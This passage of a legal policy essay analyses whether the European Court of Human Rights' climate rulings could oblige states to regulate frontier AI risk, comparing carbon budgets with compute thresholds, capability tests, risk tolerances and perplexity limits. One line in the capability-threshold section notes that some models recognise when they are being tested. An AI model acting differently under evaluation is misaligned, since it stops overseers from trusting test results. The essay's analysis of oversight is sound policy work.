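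The Dutch government probably has the strongest single means in Europe of reducing the risk, because it can refuse export licences for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. By restricting sales or attaching conditions to them, the government could in principle affect every frontier developer, though slowly, because existing machines would keep producing chips. Restricting sales would also damage one of the country's most valuable companies and strain relations with its allies. The real-prospect test covers only reasonable measures, and the Court does not impose disproportionate burdens on states, so it is very unlikely to order an embargo. A condition that buyers help to track where the most powerful chips go would be easier to defend. However, only people within Dutch jurisdiction could ask for it. Under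 *Duarte Agostinho*, the woman in Lyon could not sue the Netherlands, even if it had a better chance of protecting her than France did.

A state has direct control over the computing done in data centres in its territory. It can require operators to report unusually large training runs or to protect stored models from theft. A developer that dislikes these conditions can usually rent capacity in another country, so the state has little power over a company that is choosing where to train its next model. It has more power to prevent theft. If a model is stolen from a badly protected French data centre, France could have prevented the resulting danger.

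A small state with no frontier developer, no important chip supplier and few large data centres can still prepare for attacks. It can give hospitals backup systems that work offline, separate its power grid's controls from the internet, and require laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA. These steps would not make a catastrophe abroad less likely, but they could reduce deaths at home, and "mitigating the harm" satisfies the real-prospect test. In the climate case, the Court thought that adaptation could never be enough without cuts in emissions. But if a state creates almost no AI risk itself, adaptation may be most of what a claimant can demand. Adaptation would help much more against a criminal using AI to shut down hospitals than against a system that nobody can control.

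## Whether AI has an agreed goal and a measurable limit

Even if a government can reduce the risk from AI, both the government and any court reviewing its actions need to know how far it must reduce that risk. In the Swiss climate case, the Paris Agreement gave the European Court of Human Rights a goal, and climate scientists could convert that goal into tonnes of carbon dioxide. European states have not agreed on a comparable goal for AI, and most available measures do not measure the danger directly.

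### From a treaty goal to a national duty

The Swiss government wanted judges to look only for manifest errors in its climate policy. It pointed out that the states negotiating the Paris Agreement had chosen not to create a binding mechanism to control one another's commitments, and accused the women of trying to obtain one in Strasbourg. The women accepted that Switzerland could choose its own measures but argued that it had no discretion in setting its targets.

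The Court took a position between these two, giving states a reduced margin on aims and a wide one on means (paragraph 543). It reduced the margin on aims because of the gravity of the threat and a general consensus about what was at stake, which it connected to the states' "accepted commitments to achieve carbon neutrality". An AI claimant can say a good deal about the gravity of the threat, but consensus is harder to show because it depends on governments having already made commitments.

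The Court reasoned from this promise that states must have rules aimed at preventing warming that would cause serious and irreversible harm to human rights (paragraph 546). The global temperature goal must inform those rules, but that goal alone is not enough to judge whether a country complies, because each country has to find its own path to carbon neutrality (paragraph 547). Every state must therefore cut its emissions substantially and progressively, and aim for net zero, in principle within three decades (paragraph 548). Judge Pavli, writing on Verfassungsblog, thinks this is close to an obligation to achieve a result and goes somewhat further than other international courts have gone.

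Paragraph 550 lists five things to which a state must have due regard:

1. It should set a date for carbon neutrality and state how much it will emit until then, through a carbon budget "or another equivalent method of quantification".
2. It should set intermediate targets capable of meeting the overall goal.
3. It should provide evidence that it is meeting its targets.
4. It should keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence.
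5. It should act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent way, when it makes and carries out its laws.

The Court assesses these together, so a failure on one of them does not necessarily put a state in breach.

### The Swiss carbon budget

Global warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. *Estimating countries' additional carbon accountability for closing the mitigation gap* explains that any temperature target can therefore be translated into a carbon budget. From the start of 2020, the world could emit about 400 billion tonnes for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 300 billion for an 83% chance.

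The association multiplied these amounts by Switzerland's share of the world's population, about 0.11%. This gave Switzerland 0.44 billion tonnes for the 67% chance and 0.33 billion for the 83% chance (paragraph 569). Switzerland emits roughly 33 million tonnes a year. At that rate, the larger budget would last about thirteen years and the smaller one ten. The association assumed that emissions would fall by 34% by 2030 and by 75% by 2040. On that path, Switzerland would use up the larger budget by around 2034 and the smaller one by 2030, both before its 2050 target for net zero.

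The women had also commissioned an expert to apply the method from a 2012 policy brief that the government itself relied on. By that calculation, Switzerland's plans would use 0.2073% of the remaining global carbon budget, nearly twice its share of the world's population.

Giving every person an equal share ignores how much each country has already emitted and how much it can afford to do. The government denied that there was any established method for setting a country's share, and said the studies the women cited rested on subjective assumptions. It justified its targets partly by arguing that further cuts would be expensive, since only housing and transport offered much room for them. The women replied that this cost was irrelevant to the size of Switzerland's share, because Switzerland could meet part of its responsibility by supporting other countries.

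Science alone cannot settle this dispute. Weber, Brunner and Knutti (2026), in *Tracking country-level mitigation progress using NGHGI-consistent carbon budgets*, say that dividing the global carbon budget involves political and ethical choices. *A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions* likewise presents its main interpretation of fairness as illustrative, not definitive.

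Scientists can correct the accounting, however, and Weber and colleagues found two mismatches in the figure before the Court. Forests absorb extra carbon dioxide because people have changed the atmosphere. The global budget treats this absorption as natural, while national inventories credit much of it to the country. National totals also exclude fuel for international flights and shipping. Weber and colleagues adjusted for both mismatches and then applied a newer estimate of the global budget.

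| Estimate of Switzerland's budget from 2020, with equal shares per person | Chance of staying within 1.5°C | Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| The association's figure | 67% | 0.44 |
| The association's stricter figure | 83% | 0.33 |
| Weber and colleagues, matched to national inventories | 67% | 0.30 |
| The same, with the newer global estimate | 67% | 0.06 |

These corrections can change whether a policy is judged adequate. The emissions implied by the new climate pledge Switzerland submitted in 2025 would just fit within 0.44 billion tonnes but exceed both of the corrected figures. If the Court had made 0.44 billion tonnes the legal limit, Switzerland could now cite the judgment to defend a plan that is inadequate under better accounting.

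The choice of what counts as fair matters even more. Under some methods based on wealth or the goods it consumes, Switzerland overshoots its share, measured from 2016, by more than 2 billion tonnes, about sixty years of its domestic emissions. But if responsibility goes back to 1850 and includes emissions from land use, Switzerland has a larger budget than its plans require.

The Court avoided choosing between such methods. It declined to resolve the dispute over the studies the women cited (paragraph 557), and it agreed with Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that calculating a national carbon budget is not impossible (paragraph 571). It faulted Switzerland for not attempting to quantify its remaining budget (paragraph 572). Swiss law also had no targets for 2025 to 2030, and the Court did not accept as a substitute a promise to propose measures "in good time". Pavli notes that questions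 about each country's fair share have yet to reach the Court.

Commentators disagree about how much the judgment demands. *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism* reads it as imposing a procedural duty to quantify, with fairness as a substantive standard. Reich finds little substance in the judgment and describes it as a right to make the state plan properly.

Events since the judgment have favoured Reich's reading. Switzerland told the Committee of Ministers that its existing targets contained an "implicit carbon budget", and in September 2025 the Committee noted that the country had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". Switzerland's human rights institution had objected that this was an inventory of planned emissions rather than a budget of permitted ones. The objection seems right, since a government that plans to emit too much can also produce such an inventory. According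 to Ticinonews' *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026), the Committee returned to the case on 4 December 2026 and asked how Switzerland would meet its 2030 target, which it thought the country might miss on current plans.

### No right to a particular measure

In *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights made clear that the duty to plan does not entitle anyone to a policy of their choice. Three individuals and the environmental organisation Global 2000 had asked an Austrian minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels from set dates, such as 2025 for solid fuels and 2040 for aviation fuel. The minister answered that trade law gave her no such power, and the Austrian courts agreed.

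The Court declared the application inadmissible. Article 8 does not guarantee "a particular mitigation measure by a specific State body" under a law of the applicant's choice, because states have wide discretion over the means they use. Global 2000 had cited a projection by Austria's Environment Agency that existing measures would cut emissions by 27% between 2005 and 2030 in sectors where EU law requires 48%. The Court accepted the agency's finding but said that merely referring to it was not enough. The organisation had not explained what was wrong with Austria's regulatory framework or said that it had tried any other legal route.

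Even if the climate rules applied to AI, a claimant who asked the Court to make a particular ministry ban training runs above a certain size would probably lose for the same reason. She would have to argue that her government's whole approach to frontier AI was inadequate, and mention tests or licences only as examples of what it could have done.

### The AI treaty and the EU AI Act

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the obvious candidate for an AI equivalent of the Paris Agreement. Its signatories include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the United States. The treaty enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It was not in force by the end of 2025.

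Article 16 of the treaty requires states to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must consider how severe and likely those risks are, and whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. The treaty contains no date, quantity or level of acceptable risk. It also leaves large gaps for frontier AI, because each state may decide how to address the risks from private companies, national security is exempt, and research on systems not yet available for use is mostly not covered.

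This treaty could support an argument that European states recognise a duty to manage AI risks. It would not help a court decide whether a state's aims are ambitious enough, even if more states ratified it.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific, but it binds only the EU's 27 members, whereas the Council of Europe has 46. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act allows the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026.

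In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's other rules, to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, and the EU's institutions negotiated over the proposal in 2026. The delay would apply to the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. It would not apply to the duties on the most capable models, so it gives little support to a claimant worried about catastrophe.

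A developer can lawfully exceed the figure of 10²⁵, but doing so triggers extra scrutiny. The Act sets no limit on how much risk may remain after that scrutiny. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to consider risks including loss of control but lets each developer define what level of risk is acceptable.

Governments came closest to promising a shared limit in May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU said in a statement at the Seoul AI summit that they would develop common thresholds for severe risks. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any such thresholds. The Seoul statement resembles the 1992 UN climate convention more than the Paris Agreement. In the convention, states undertook to prevent dangerous interference with the climate without saying how much warming was dangerous. They did not agree on a temperature limit until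 the Paris Agreement, 23 years later.

On the present evidence, a court would probably allow governments wide discretion over both their aims for AI and their means of pursuing them. The gravity of the danger might lead the court to examine a government's reasons more closely, but the judges would have no agreed aim to hold the government to.

### Training compute

The EU's threshold is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is practical because a regulator can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips and how long they will run. Every other measure considered here requires at least a partly trained model.

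The total compute used to train AI models does not measure their combined danger. Ten power stations that each emit a million tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet as much as one that emits ten million. Ten models trained with 10²⁴ operations each use as much compute in total as one trained with 10²⁵, but possibly none of them can do what the larger model can. No one has found a total amount of compute that the world can use before a catastrophe becomes likely.

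The threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take only 1.25 × 10²⁴, and the threshold would have to fall to that number to cover models of the same ability. The Act allows the Commission to adjust the threshold for this reason, but it would have to keep doing so. A count of training operations also doesn't capture the ability developers can add by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a model work for longer on each question after training.

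Legislators who regulate AI by training compute have not agreed on a threshold either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

States could in theory divide compute between them. If they capped the world's training compute at 10²⁷ operations a year and shared it by population, Switzerland would receive about 1.1 × 10²⁴, a ninth of the EU's threshold. No Swiss company could then train a frontier model without buying or borrowing other countries' shares, though larger countries still could. The cap would limit the number of large models, which may reduce the danger somewhat. But most of the danger may come from the few largest runs, and dividing the total would not prevent those.

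### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as guiding an untrained person through producing a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network without help. Several leading developers have set such thresholds and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them.

These thresholds measure the danger more directly than compute does. A more efficient algorithm does not help a developer get round them, because testers measure what the model can do rather than how much compute was used to train it. They also remove the problem of national shares. Capabilities do not add up to a total that could be divided among states, but every state can apply the same threshold to every developer on its territory, just as it can apply the same safety standard to every lift.

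The tests make a limit difficult to measure. A model that fails a task when simply asked to do it may succeed after further training or with better tools, so the result depends on how much effort the tester makes. A developer that writes its own test can make a warning too easy or too hard to trigger, whichever suits the company. Some models can also recognise a test, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

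Tests of a finished model also come late, because by then the developer already has the model. The duty to assess a dangerous activity in advance could partly address this problem, especially if it included tests at intervals during training.

Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not settle how much danger is acceptable. A highly capable model in a well-guarded laboratory may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download. Each state would still have to decide what safeguards a given ability requires, because no treaty specifies them.

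### Numerical risk tolerances

A government could instead set a maximum probability of catastrophe, much as aviation authorities do when they certify large aircraft. They expect any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour.

An annual limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe is the AI measure most like a carbon budget, because small, independent risks can be added together. If states tolerated a one in 10,000 chance each year and there were five frontier developers, each developer's share could be one in 50,000. A sixth developer would need part of the others' shares. States would have to bargain over these shares, as they do over carbon, and a state without a developer might want a share in reserve.

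The carbon budget depends on a risk tolerance. When the association moved from a 67% to an 83% chance of staying within 1.5°C, Switzerland's budget shrank by a quarter, and no climate scientist could say which chance was right. The need for a value judgement about how much risk to accept is therefore not an objection to setting a risk tolerance for AI.

The objection is that nobody can measure the risk. Aviation engineers have records of how often parts fail over millions of flights, but the UN's scientific panel on AI has found no reliable estimate of the likelihood of outcomes such as human extinction. A developer could report almost any probability by choosing suitable assumptions, and an inspector could not prove it wrong. Better algorithms could make last year's estimate worthless, although the tolerance would still apply because it concerns the outcome. Adding up the risks would also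 fail if the models shared a hidden flaw.

A court trying to enforce such a tolerance would therefore have a clear limit but no way to tell whether anyone had exceeded it. It would have to choose between rival experts, which the European Commission of Human Rights refused to do in the case about nuclear tests near Tahiti.

### Prediction loss

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, the limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

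Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's prediction loss, and lower values of either mean better prediction. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in the algorithms used to train a model on text. But each perplexity figure describes a single model, and figures for different models cannot be added into a total for states to divide among themselves.

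Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks instead of predicting text, so it can make the model more capable without improving its perplexity.

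A developer could game the measure by making the model's predictions less confident, which raises the perplexity even though the model still ranks the same words first. Perplexity also depends on the text, because computer code and novels are not equally predictable. Developers would all have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data. Kaplan's objections are strong if perplexity is the only limit, but they matter less if a regulator uses it as a warning sign alongside other tests, since a sudden improvement in prediction would still be a good reason to examine a model closely.

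The larger problem for the Strasbourg court is that the proposal came from companies. The Court narrowed the margin of appreciation on climate aims because governments had accepted commitments, and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot accept commitments on a government's behalf. An agreement between the companies could still show that a limit is practicable, which would make it harder for a government to argue that nothing can be measured.

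### A binding threshold in place of a budget

A claimant in an AI case can answer that she does not need a budget, because paragraph 550 allows an equivalent method of quantification and most of its requirements concern planning, evidence and timely action. She could ask for a law with a numerical threshold, stricter safeguards at each stage above it, published evidence of compliance and regular updates. Regulators could use compute to decide which training runs to examine and capability tests to decide what to do next, without dividing a global limit between states.

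Switzerland lost because it had not quantified a limit on its emissions and had left gaps in its targets, not because it had exceeded a carbon budget of 0.44 billion tonnes. A government that has set no threshold for frontier AI and promises to legislate when the time is right has made similar mistakes. This is a good answer to the objection that AI has nothing like a carbon budget.

It is a weaker answer to the objection that AI has no agreed goal. Paragraph 550 requires the quantification to be "in line with the overarching goal", and without a goal any number would meet that requirement. Suppose a government requires a licence for training runs above 10³⁰ operations, far more than any developer can manage today. It would have a number and a binding law, and could prove perfect compliance. In the climate case, the association could show that the plan was inadequate by calculating that the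 carbon budget would run out in 2034. An AI claimant could not make such a calculation. She would have to show that models well below the threshold are already dangerous, which is much harder, though possible where test results are clear.

Weber and colleagues found that Switzerland's plans exceed its share of the carbon budget for 1.5°C under almost every method of dividing that budget, so a judge could accept that conclusion without choosing a method. Similarly, if a government's rules exempted an AI model that raised serious concern on compute, capability tests and prediction loss alike, a court could find the rules inadequate without deciding which measure is best. Where the measures disagreed, the court would have to defer to the government.

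The threshold argument would do little against France or Germany. They could point to the AI Act, which already contains a numerical threshold and binding duties. The claimant would then have to argue that those duties are too weak, which she can't do without a goal. The argument would be more useful against a state outside the EU that hosts a leading developer and has no binding threshold of its own. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, could be such a state, because the AI Act applies to the company's models only if it offers them in the EU.
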